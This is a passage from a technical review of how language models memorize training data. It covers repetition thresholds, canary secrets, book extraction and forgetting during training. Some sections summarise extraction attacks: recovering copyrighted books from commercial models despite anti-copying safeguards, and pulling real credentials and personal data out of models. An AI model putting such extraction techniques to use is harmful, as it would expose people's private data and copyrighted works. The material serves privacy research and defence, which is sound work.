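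Hubble is also the best test so far of how the rest of the training data affects the number of copies needed. If the additional text in the larger collection is mostly new sequences, the sum of squared counts grows fivefold, and the critical count should rise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If every repeated text also became five times as common, the critical count would rise by a factor of 5.

| Change | Prediction for the critical count | Result |
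|---|---|---|
| 500 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion | 2.2 times as high if the added text is new | Weaker memorization at the same count on nearly all tasks |
| 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion | 2.8 times lower | Memorization detectable with fewer copies |
| All copies in the last quarter of training instead of the first | No change | No memorization of early copies, more than usual of late ones |

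The first two results go in the predicted direction but do not confirm the square root. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the collection. Taken literally, this means that five times as much data would require five times as many copies, whereas a square root would require about 2.2 times as many. The inserted counts are a factor of four apart, so a 2.2-fold increase would shift a curve by little more than half a step and a fivefold increase by slightly more than one. Telling the two apart takes careful interpolation between the measured points.

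The third result contradicts the plain interference view and fits memories in which new patterns overwrite older ones. Versions of the models saved during training showed that they forgot the inserted texts once those texts no longer appeared in the training data. Forgetting may therefore also explain the effect of more data, since copies of a text in the larger collection are on average five times as far apart and the model has more time to forget each one before the next. Interference and forgetting both predict weaker memorization in the larger collection, and the main comparison can't separate them because it changed the amount of other text and the spacing of the copies together.

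Wei and colleagues also trained models with only one category of insertions and found the same memorization as in models with all the categories. This is only weak evidence about interference, because the insertions were too small a part of the data. Even if every inserted token had belonged to a text with 256 copies, the insertions would have raised the critical count in the smaller collection by less than 10%.

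*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained models on a collection containing repeated book excerpts. With ordinary training, extraction grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then leveled off. Other models had to fill in the middle of each excerpt from the text on both sides, and the excerpt was split differently at each repetition. These models memorized more slowly at first, but after many repetitions they reproduced more short spans than the ordinary models did. The effect of repetition therefore depends partly on whether the text is presented the same way each time.

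### Whole books

Famous books are probably among the most heavily repeated long texts, because websites quote them and host extra copies. They have also received close attention because of copyright law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They computed the probability that a model given 50 tokens from a book would produce exactly the next 50, and repeated this every ten characters through the book. The table gives the share of each of two books that lay within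 passages above a given probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | The same, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable from either Llama model in the table, even at a cutoff of only 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. It could also write out almost the whole *Harry Potter* book when given the first few words of its first chapter.

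The contrast between famous and obscure books fits all versions of the idea that repetition matters, but outsiders can't use it to measure a critical count because they don't know how many copies and quotations each model was trained on. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, and the newer one was trained on far more text, which weakened memorization in the Hubble experiments. Yet the newer model reproduces much more of *Harry Potter*. Its training data may have contained more copies of the book, or Meta may have changed how often or how late in training the book appeared.

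Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that the risk extends to commercial systems with safeguards against copying. In 2025 they recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long stretches of nearly verbatim text. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%. A model may have memorized more of a book than these low figures suggest. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter.

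### Many thresholds or one gradual effect?

Extraction rises smoothly over a wide range of repetition counts, whereas interference theory predicts a jump. This does not refute the theory by itself, because the curves are averages over many sequences. Suppose a model reproduces each of five passages perfectly once it has seen enough copies, and not at all before. If the passages need 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 copies, the average extraction rate rises in five steps of 20 percentage points, even though each passage has a single sharp threshold.

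| Copies of each passage | Passages above their critical count | Average extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 16 | 2 | 40% |
| 64 | 3 | 60% |
| 256 | 4 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 5 | 100% |

Each fourfold increase in copies adds 20 percentage points to the average, so the average follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as it did for GPT-Neo. But the averages would be the same if all five passages were alike and the chance of reproducing each one rose gradually from 20% to 100%, so average extraction rates can't be used to distinguish the two cases, however much data is collected.

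The first explanation also poses a problem for the theory, because the critical counts within one model would have to vary by a factor of about 450 to produce a straight line from 2 to 900 copies. The interference formula gives every sequence in a model the same critical count, since all of them compete with the same data, so the variation must come from factors the formula leaves out.

Several factors could affect how many copies a model needs to memorize a passage. Predictable text needs fewer, because the model already gets most of its tokens right. *Position* (2026) notes that apparent cases of memorization after one presentation are often templates or common patterns that the model could reconstruct. Altered copies matter too, since a passage with three exact copies may also have a hundred near-copies that the count leaves out. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*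 (2026) compared memorized and non-memorized sequences that had nearly the same loss at the start and improved by nearly the same amount in one training step. It concludes that overlap with other training text still affects which ones a model memorizes. The number of presentations needed can also change during training, as it did in the random-string experiments of Nguyen and colleagues.

Researchers who record only whether a model reproduces a passage exactly can also make the opposite mistake, and see a jump where the effect is gradual. If repetition slowly raises the average probability of each token from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and then 0.99, the probability of a 50-token passage rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 0.5%, 8% and 61%. The jump for GPT-2's links could therefore come from this way of measuring extraction rather than from interference.

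Extraction probabilities suggest that memorization builds up both below and above the point where extraction succeeds. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) selected passages that were extractable from all three sizes of Llama 2 and found that the larger models gave them much higher probabilities. Passages that a smaller model reproduced almost verbatim often, though not always, became exactly extractable in a larger one. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) put unrelated or related documents in front of 50,000 prompts. Most of the passages that became extractable or stopped being extractable were already close to their cutoff, a probability of about 1 in 9 million for 32 tokens.

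To distinguish many sharp thresholds from a gradual effect, researchers would need the probability of each token in each passage, not only the share of passages extracted. At 64 copies in the example above, sharp thresholds would leave three passages near certainty and two near the level of unseen text, while a gradual effect would put all five in between. The passages would have to be equally predictable and have no altered copies elsewhere in the data. Better still, researchers could train several models on the same data, varying only the number of copies of each passage, to plot a separate curve of probability against copies for each one.

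Hubble comes close to this because it assigns the number of copies at random, but each passage has the same number in all the main models that contain the insertions. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that most earlier studies relied on repeats already in the data or tested only a few counts. Its own experiments set the frequency of sensitive data at six levels, but they do so during fine-tuning, where a secret competes with far less text than in pretraining.

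Even a sharp curve for each passage would not establish interference as the cause, because a token's probability could also jump for other reasons. A more specific test would change only how unevenly the remaining text repeats, while keeping the size of the collection, the number of training steps and the placement of the inserted passages fixed. If interference is the cause, more uneven repetition should shift every passage's curve toward higher counts.

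## Can a secret seen only a few times be recovered? Canary experiments

Canaries are better than real passages for measuring the effect of repetition, because a model cannot use its knowledge of English to guess a random secret, and the secret has no altered copies that researchers could miss when counting how often it appears.

### One sentence in five megabytes of news

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and were the standard language models before transformers. They added one sentence containing a nine-digit social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to predict the next character. They stopped training when the network predicted unseen text best. Given the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the network produced the other six by greedy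 decoding.

Their canaries consisted of the phrase "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, so there were a billion candidates. In one model, the inserted number was the most probable candidate, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. The next few candidates differed from it only slightly, as one would expect if the network retrieves the digits one by one and can get a single digit wrong. But greedy decoding from the phrase alone would have missed the inserted number, because the most probable first digit was 0 and the number began with 2.

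To find such a number without knowing it, Carlini and colleagues searched a tree of partly written numbers, always extending the most probable one. This took about 100,000 queries to the model instead of a billion. To compute exposure faster, they fitted a skewed normal curve to the log-probabilities of a sample of candidates and estimated how many candidates were more probable than the secret. This estimate can exceed the true maximum of 30 if the secret is much more probable than the other candidates. The search always succeeded above an estimated exposure of 33 and never below 31. The transition is sharp partly because the search returns only its best candidate, so a secret in second place counts as a failure.

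The network was too small to hold its training text. Its weights took up 0.6 megabytes after the researchers rounded them to 8 bits, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the compressed text. The canary occurred only once in that text, although the network processed it again on every training pass. It still ranked first after the rounding, which is strong evidence that rarity does not protect a secret in an overloaded memory.

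### How much other text there is

| Model | Training data | Copies of the canary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level network | 5 MB of news | 1 | Extractable |
| English–Vietnamese translation | 100,000 sentence pairs | 1 | Exposure of about 10 |
| English–Vietnamese translation | 100,000 sentence pairs | 4 | Completely memorized |
| Word-level network | 500 MB of Wikipedia | 5 | Extractable with some training settings |
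| Smart Compose | About a billion word sequences | 10,000 | Exposure of about 10 |

Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, learned from the mail of millions of users. Its canaries contained random words. The model showed no measurable memorization of canaries that made up one in a billion training sequences, and even a canary repeated 10,000 times was far from extractable.

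The translation model needed four copies among 100,000 sentence pairs, and Smart Compose had 10,000 times as many sequences. Smart Compose should therefore have needed about 400 copies if the number of copies needed grows with the square root of the amount of text, or about 40,000 if it grows in proportion to the amount of text, as the Hubble experiments suggested. The Smart Compose result fits proportional growth better, but the comparison is rough because the models, the kinds of secret and the number of training passes all differed.

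### When the network learns the canary

Carlini and colleagues also tracked exposure during training. When the network trained on a tenth of the news text, exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three. It jumped each time the network trained on the canary, then fluctuated and sometimes fell. With a twentieth of the text, exposure peaked in the tenth pass, when the network also predicted unseen text best. Exposure did not rise further as the network continued to fit its training text more closely. The network therefore memorized the canary while it was still learning general patterns, and stopping training early would not have prevented this. Weight decay and dropout, two standard methods against overfitting, did not noticeably lower exposure either.

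Limiting how much each example could change the weights had a much larger effect. Training with differential privacy reduced the canary's estimated exposure from 31 to 2.8, even at ε = 10⁹, which is too high for the formal guarantee to mean anything. The added noise was tiny at that setting, so the limit on each example's gradient probably caused most of the reduction. This supports the learning-speed view, because the model's capacity and the canary's repetition count stayed the same.

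The effect of batch size is harder to interpret. Among networks of the same size, average exposure rose from 9.0 with batches of 16 examples to 32.5 with batches of 128, even though a canary makes up a smaller share of a larger batch. The networks reached nearly the same final loss. Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass through the data, so the networks trained on them may have needed more passes, and therefore more presentations of the canary, to reach that loss.

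### Secrets in the Enron emails

To check that the problem also affected real secrets, Carlini and colleagues trained networks on emails that US regulators had released while investigating the energy company Enron. They trained a separate network for each employee who had sent a social security or credit card number. Their search recovered three of the ten numbers (one social security number and two credit card numbers).

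The other five social security numbers had exposures between 10 and 22, out of a possible 30. An exposure of 22 puts a number among roughly the top 240 of a billion candidates, so the network leaked most of the information in it even though the search failed. Each network was trained on only a few megabytes of one person's mail, so the experiment does not show what happens to a secret in a model trained on web-scale data.

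### Four-digit codes in modern models

Schwarzschild and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, ran much more controlled tests on models that had already finished their main training. Each fine-tuning example consists of an input, such as a user's request, and a response. The team computed the loss only on the response. In their main experiment, they trained models on 66,176 examples to rewrite rough emails. The team invented 64 senders, each with a name, an address and a random four-digit code that appeared at the end of the rewritten email. In the input, the code was either visible or replaced by "[redacted]". Each canary appeared between 2 and 64 times and replaced ordinary examples, so the amount of training stayed the same.

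After training, the researchers masked the code in the input and ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possibilities. They also checked whether greedy decoding produced it. The email experiment used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Other experiments used financial questions, bank customers' queries (with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B) and screenshots containing longer codes of letters and digits.

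When the code was not visible in the input during training, a few copies were often enough for the model to memorize it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a code that appeared once among 10,000 screenshot examples had a median exposure of 4.1, putting it in the top 6% of candidates. With two copies, the median was 10.0, or about 20th among 20,000 candidates. With 64 copies in the email experiment, greedy decoding recovered every code from every model.

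These results can be compared with a linear memory, where the wrong answers' scores follow a normal distribution and the correct score rises in proportion to the number of copies. If a secret's score is z standard deviations above the average candidate's, then

exposure = −log₂(1 − Φ(z))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. An untrained code has a median exposure of about 1, which corresponds to z = 0. First place among 10,000 candidates requires a z of about 3.7. The table converts median exposures into z for codes hidden during training.

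| Model and task | Copies | Median exposure | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1, then 2 | 4.1, then 10.0 | 1.6, then 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank queries | 4, then 8 | 3.95, then 8.90 | 1.5, then 2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, emails | 8, then 16 | 4, then the maximum | 1.5, then at least 3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, financial questions | 16, then 32 | 2.46, then the maximum | 0.9, then at least 3.7 |

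In the first two rows, doubling the number of copies almost exactly doubles the score, as in a linear memory. In the last two, the score grows faster than the number of copies. The learning-speed view could explain this difference. In the first row, codes with one and two copies came from the same training runs, so the model had equal practice at memorizing codes. In the other rows, the number of copies doubled for every canary, which also doubled the practice. But GPT-OSS-20B does not show the faster growth, so practice can't fully explain the difference.

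In all four cases, median exposure rose most of the way to its maximum over a single doubling of the repetition count. Extraction from GPT-Neo, by contrast, rose gradually from 2 copies to 900. This suggests that GPT-Neo's smooth average combined many steeper curves, each rising over its own range of repetition counts. That range also differed between the experiments here, but the difference is weak evidence about the effect of model size because the researchers chose a separate learning rate for each model and task. Exposure also depended on when the copies appeared and which other canaries the model trained with.

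### Visible codes leave almost no trace

The most important result is that the model barely memorized codes it could see in the input during training, even though it had to write them in its response as often as the hidden ones.

| Model and task | Copies with the code visible | Median exposure | Copies that gave the maximum when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank queries | 64 | Below 1.2 | 16 |
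| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 128 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B, financial questions | 512 | 0.87 | 32 |

Models trained with a code visible in the input learned to copy it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced that code with a new one, the text models produced the new code every time. With no code in the input, the models had almost no information about the original code, even though they had written it hundreds of times.

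The size of the training error can explain this. Suppose a model that can copy gives each visible digit a probability of 0.999. The error is then 0.001, and 512 copies add up to a total error of about 0.5. A hidden digit starts with a probability of about 0.1 and an error of 0.9, so one copy with the digit hidden can change the weights more than 512 copies with it visible. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B could copy all 256 test codes before fine-tuning began. The small remaining correction can also improve copying without linking the code to the sender's name.

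A large error alone does not make a secret recoverable. In another version of the email experiment, the input contained the code in disguise, either as a binary number or as a series of fruit names. The untrained models could not decode any of the 256 test codes, so the errors were large at first. After 64 copies, both models produced every training code when given its disguised form. Neither could decode any new binary numbers, so they had memorized pairs of disguised and ordinary codes instead of learning the conversion rule. Without the disguised form in the input, greedy decoding recovered none of the training codes, although their exposure was often well above chance.

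In associative memory terms, the disguised code had become the part of the key that retrieval depended on. The secret was stored in the weights, but the sender's name alone was a poor cue for it.

Repetition count alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a secret can be recovered. A code with 512 visible copies can be harder to recover than one with a single hidden copy. The learning-speed view replaces the count with the total amount written into the weights. That would be a better measure if it included only the corrections that link the secret to the cue someone will later use, but an outsider can't calculate this total from the training data.

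### Ranking first without appearing in the output

An overloaded linear memory can keep the correct answer near the top of the ranking even when it no longer ranks it first, a weaker form of success that Barnfield and colleagues call listwise retrieval. Canaries show the same pattern in reverse, with their rank improving as copies are added, long before greedy decoding can produce them. The table gives the range across four vision-language models that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on screenshots with hidden codes.

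| Copies | Codes ranked first among 20,000 candidates | Codes produced by greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Some | None |
| 8 | 28% to 99.5% | 0% to 64% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

With 16 copies of each code, the largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, ranked 199 of 216 codes first but produced only 73. Part of this gap arises because the test ranked each code among only 20,000 of about 8.8 trillion possible values, so a code that came first could still have hundreds of millions of others ahead of it. Four-digit codes don't have this problem, because the researchers ranked all 10,000.

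An attacker who can try 100 door codes only needs the correct code to be among the model's 100 most likely guesses. But a long access key has too many possible values to list, so the model must produce nearly every character unaided.

### Rare sequences in ordinary training text

Canaries are artificial, so it helps to know how often models reproduce rare text that nobody planted. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined all the sequences that the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, reproduce from their public training data. A sequence counted as memorized if greedy decoding continued its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. They sorted these sequences into three groups:

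- **Recitation:** the sequence has at least six copies in the data, like many licenses and Bible verses.
- **Reconstruction:** it follows a simple template, such as a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers, so a model could complete it without having seen it.
- **Recollection:** it has five copies or fewer and follows no such template.

Recollection made up 4.49% of the memorized sequences in the smallest model and 11.34% in the largest. It grew faster with model size than the other groups did, and its share also rose during most of the largest model's training. Both the interference view and the learning-speed view predict that larger models will memorize rarer text. The chance that a given rare sequence is memorized is much lower than these shares of memorized text, because most text is rare.

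Many recollected sequences are also less rare than they look. They include legal and religious texts that exist in slightly different versions, and code built on templates too complex for the researchers' filter to catch. The list of memorized sequences is also a little unreliable. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* could not reproduce about 10% to 20% of the sequences it sampled from that list, probably because small numerical differences changed occasional tokens.

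Prashanth and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict which sequences Pythia memorizes. Rare sequences were more likely to be memorized if they had an unusual beginning and a predictable continuation. They suggest that an unusual beginning serves as a unique index for what follows. In associative memory terms, it is a key that overlaps little with other keys. A password after "password:" has a very common beginning and an unpredictable continuation, so this result suggests that passwords are harder to memorize than most rare text.

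Rare tokens also made memorization less likely, but Morris and colleagues found the strongest memorization in sequences with the rarest words. The two studies measured memorization differently. A sequence with rare words contains more information, so a model can memorize more bits of it and still fail to reproduce it exactly.

They also found that copies beyond the fifth hardly affected the predicted chance of memorization, which seems to contradict the GPT-Neo results. However, the statistical model also used Pythia's loss on each sequence, which repetition lowers, so most of the effect of repetition may have shown up in the loss instead of the number of copies.

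### Real credentials and personal data

Studies of real personal data have found mixed results. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from their public pretraining data, in 32 languages. When prompted with the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model (13 billion parameters) produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

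Most of these successes can be explained without memorization because the prompt often contained most of the answer, such as the person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When the researchers counted only cases with little overlap between prompt and answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. When they prompted the models with a person's name, about 80% of the email addresses recovered were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name in a common format. The models could also guess addresses that were not in their training data.

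A model can have memorized an address even when the overlap is large, so Luo and colleagues may have excluded some real cases. But the probability of the correct answer rose with the overlap in nearly the same way for training and unseen data, and membership inference scored only 0.5 to 0.6. The typical address therefore left little trace. These averages don't show what happens to an address that appears on dozens of pages.

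Access keys for online services are a different case, because people copy them along with the code that uses them. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, report recovering real credentials from commercial models that return only text. However, *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) points out that code models also invent fake keys, so a string in the right format is not evidence of memorization.

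Users also reveal secrets in conversations with chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 distinct real keys in users' prompts across 84 conversations, because some users had sent the same key and prompt repeatedly. If a developer fine-tuned a model on such conversations and computed the loss only on the responses, a key repeated in the response would be like a visible code, and the model would probably memorize little of it. Computing the loss on the users' messages too would train the model to predict the key itself, which is much closer to the hidden-code experiments.

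### What canaries miss

A canary test can overstate the risk to real secrets. The tester knows the secret's format and the exact text before it, both of which an outsider may have to guess. Many canaries are also deliberately unusual, so their keys overlap little with those of other text. Carlini and colleagues recommend such outliers for estimating the worst case and more ordinary sequences for the average.

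Canary tests can also understate the risk. People often choose passwords that are easier to guess than random digits, and a real secret may appear in several contexts, which gives an attacker more than one usable cue. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) object more fundamentally that exposure assumes a secret is an isolated oddity that does not help the model with its task. In models that predict where people will go next, the sensitive information is the pattern the model is supposed to learn. In some settings, up to 85% of the training trajectories showed strong signs of memorization, and these measurements did not correlate with the models' exposure scores for canaries. A language model trained on medical notes or private messages could have the same problem, although a random password does fit the assumption.

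Results from fine-tuning are also hard to apply to pretraining. With 16 copies each, the 64 canaries in the email experiment made up 1.5% of the data, and each canary accounted for about one in 4,100 examples. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens divided into passages of 500, a password with 16 copies would appear in about one passage in two billion. The results for Smart Compose suggest that this difference in frequency matters a lot.

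Pretraining also usually computes the loss on every token. If a web page contains a password three times, the first occurrence is like a hidden code, because nothing earlier on the page reveals it, and the later two are like visible codes. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that has not yet learned to copy could memorize even a visible code, so the later occurrences might also be memorized early in pretraining.

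## Does other training data erase or protect a stored sequence?

After a model memorizes a code early in pretraining, it continues to train almost entirely on unrelated text. On the interference view, other text only adds noise, so removing some of it should make a rare secret easier to retrieve, and adding more should make the secret harder to retrieve. Removal experiments have mostly matched this prediction, but adding similar secrets has often strengthened a model's memory of those it had already memorized.

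### What a single update does to a sequence

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Florian Eichin and colleagues worked out how much each part of a training update raises or lowers the loss on a particular sequence. They split the change into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how steeply the sequence's loss changes as the weights move, and update size is how far they move. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the sequence's loss fastest. It is positive if the update helps the model predict the sequence, negative if it hurts, and zero if the two directions are orthogonal. The formula applies separately to each training sequence's contribution in a batch and to weight decay, and these changes add up exactly to the total.

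Suppose the sensitivity is 10 and each contribution moves the weights by 0.01. A copy of the sequence with an alignment of 0.3 lowers the sequence's loss by 0.03. A contribution from other text with an alignment of −0.02 raises that loss by 0.002, so 15 such contributions undo the effect of one copy.

Eichin and colleagues studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled 128 sequences, 32 from each of four classes. The table gives average results for the 1-billion-parameter model during most of its training.

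| Copies in the data | Extractable | Alignment with the sequence's own update | Alignment with other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | yes | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| 5 or fewer | yes | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| More than 5 | no | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| 5 or fewer | no | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Alignment between the often-repeated memorized sequences and other text turned negative by step 256 of 143,000 and kept falling. Weight decay also worked against these sequences. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other updates continually weaken the model's memory of them, so it needs more copies to restore them, while memorized rare sequences need little restoring. Both effects were weaker in larger models.

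This explains how a rare sequence can last, but not why the model memorized it. The rare sequences that the model memorized and those it didn't were equally close to orthogonal to other text, but they differed in how well each sequence's own updates aligned with it.

Repetition could also explain the negative alignment of repeated sequences. As training settles, the gradients from different training examples roughly cancel. If hundreds of copies of a sequence keep pushing the weights one way, the rest of the data must push them back. With only two copies, there is almost nothing to cancel. The repeated sequences that the model did not memorize are evidence against this explanation, unless they had far fewer copies than the memorized ones.

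These measurements come from simulated updates because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimizer's internal state. At each saved checkpoint, the researchers added their sequences to a batch of training text and computed the update that would have followed. They left out the optimizer's running average of past gradients and used 256 other sequences to estimate how the optimizer would scale each weight's step. They excluded code and any text with more than a few digits, so the samples contain little that resembles a password.

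Even so, the measurements help predict whether a sequence is memorized. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only a sequence's loss could tell memorized sequences from the others with 84.4% accuracy. Adding sensitivity, update size and the alignments raised this to 90.6%, and accuracy with all these measurements peaked at 96.1% by step 40,000.

### Why some rare items escape interference

In a linear layer, each gradient is the outer product of an error and a key, so the dot product of two gradients is the overlap between the errors times the overlap between the keys. If either overlap is zero, the two updates are orthogonal and neither input disturbs the other. The layer can therefore retain a pair that appears once in the training data even if another pair appears a million times.

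Random keys rarely allow this. In the earlier memory with d = 1,000, the 10,000 pairs with 30 copies have keys pointing in all directions, so no key can be orthogonal to all of them. Every secret faces about the same interference and needs about 14.5 copies.

Now suppose the keys of those frequent pairs all lie within 500 of the 1,000 dimensions. A secret whose key lies in the other 500 dimensions gets no interference from them and needs only about 1.5 copies. A secret whose key lies in the same 500 dimensions as the frequent keys gets twice as much interference power as before and needs about 20 copies. The average interference across all directions is unchanged, but the critical counts of the two secrets differ by a factor of 13.

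The random-vector formula averages over these differences, so it cannot identify which secrets escape. Identifying them requires the keys the model has learned. Prashanth and colleagues found that unusual beginnings make rare sequences easier to memorize, which is consistent with this account.

### How stored sequences fade

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found early evidence that later training hides secrets. They trained a speech recognition model on 20 copies of each canary, then removed the canaries and continued training. Average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps, which made the secrets about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2. They also inserted canaries made of random tokens into a single training batch for a language model with 110 million parameters. Exposure reached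 only about 2, then returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. Canaries with more copies started with higher exposure and took longer to fade.

But information about an example can remain in the model after the example fades. Jagielski and colleagues gave an observer the full training set and exact batch order for a small image classifier. By repeating the training with and without an example, the observer could detect it with 97% accuracy dozens of passes later. An observer without that knowledge gradually lost the ability to detect the example. This agrees with the description of a linear layer as a sum in which nothing is deleted and only retrieval can fail.

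Jagielski and colleagues also analyzed a model that estimates the average of a stream of random vectors. They compared two training runs that began with opposite examples, v and −v. Their upper limit on the difference between the resulting models is proportional to

vᵀΣ⁻¹v / k

where k is the number of later steps and Σ is the covariance of the later data, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The limit shrinks as training continues, but it is higher if v points in a direction in which the other data hardly vary. An outlier can therefore leave a more lasting trace, for much the same reason that a secret in the unused 500 dimensions survives.

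In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how memorization fades in the Pythia models. They compared the change in a training batch's probability with the change in the probability of unseen text over the same steps. For example, if the log-probability of the batch rises by 5 and that of unseen text rises by 3, training on the batch accounts for the remaining 2. They tested about 14,300 training sequences on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

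Every batch left a trace right after the model trained on it. The trace then shrank, but after 25,000 steps its average size leveled off above zero, except in the smallest model, which retained nothing measurable. Larger models retained more. At the end of the first pass over the data, models remembered the most recent batches best, and many earlier ones had no detectable effect. Pythia's developers had found that order had no effect on memorization, and Lesci and colleagues suspect that different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement. The results from Lesci and colleagues are averages, so they can't rule out a lasting memory of one unusual sequence.

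### Late copies and learning rates

Schwarzschild and colleagues directly tested how timing affects the memorization of secrets by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on bank queries, with hidden codes placed at different points in the training. At a constant learning rate, the model memorized codes more strongly from eight copies in the last fifth of training than from 16 copies in the first fifth. Median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 for the late codes, but only 9.29 for the early ones.

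When the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does in practice, the order reversed. The table gives the median exposure in another set of runs for codes with eight copies.

| Position of the copies | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The falling learning rate started at twice the constant one. In the middle of training, the two rates were about equal on average, and so were the exposures. In the last fifth, the falling rate was about 30 times lower than in the first fifth, so the final copies hardly changed the weights. Lesci and colleagues found the opposite pattern even though Pythia's learning rate also fell. However, they measured at the end of the first pass, about two thirds of the way through training, when the rate was still at least about a quarter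 of its peak.

These results resemble the behavior of an overwriting memory, in which the learning rate determines both how strongly the network stores a new item and how much it weakens old ones. Like the Hubble experiments, they contradict the plain interference view. But language models can keep more than the newest items. The overwriting Hopfield networks that Karandashev and colleagues describe permanently lose patterns that drop out of memory, whereas Pythia's traces leveled off. Some secrets that a language model has apparently forgotten can also come back without the model training on another copy.

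### Removing some items exposes others

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each only once. They then generated text from 25,000 random prompts and looked for the addresses. Some addresses that the model had stopped producing reappeared after it trained on text that shared parts of them.

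The researchers also removed every address they had extracted, retrained the model from the same starting point and used the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not. After four rounds of removal, greedy decoding produced no more. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance, they retrained five models without removing anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal.

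Interference theory predicts an effect in this direction. The newly exposed addresses had already been more probable than most under the original model, so a small reduction in competition may have been enough to expose them. Greedy decoding returns only one answer per prompt, so removing the top answer can make the model return the second most probable one, just as removing Omar's pair restores Maria's code.

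Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, had found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where removing the most exposed training examples exposes others. They used membership inference on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training images, with a cutoff that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of unseen images. The attack detected 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were hardest to detect. When the researchers removed the 5,000 easiest to detect and trained new models, the attack detected 0.6% of those same 45,000.

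The effect depended on which images the researchers removed rather than on how much capacity this freed. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing the 5,000 images with unrelated ones that had random labels, which the models would have to memorize. The remaining original images stayed as exposed as before. Removing 5,000 random images instead had almost no effect.

The effect was local. For ten of the images that became much easier to detect, removing 25 carefully chosen images produced more than half of the effect of removing all 5,000. The random-key formula doesn't capture this because it treats all images with one copy alike. Under the formula, removing any tenth of them would lower the critical count by about 5%.

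Interference between similar keys could explain why a few neighbors matter so much. Another possible explanation is that a neighbor can help the model classify an image it has never seen, so training on that image makes less difference. This second explanation can't apply to a random code, because no other record helps predict it. It could apply to email addresses, which often contain a name and a familiar domain.

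### Adding similar items can strengthen a memory

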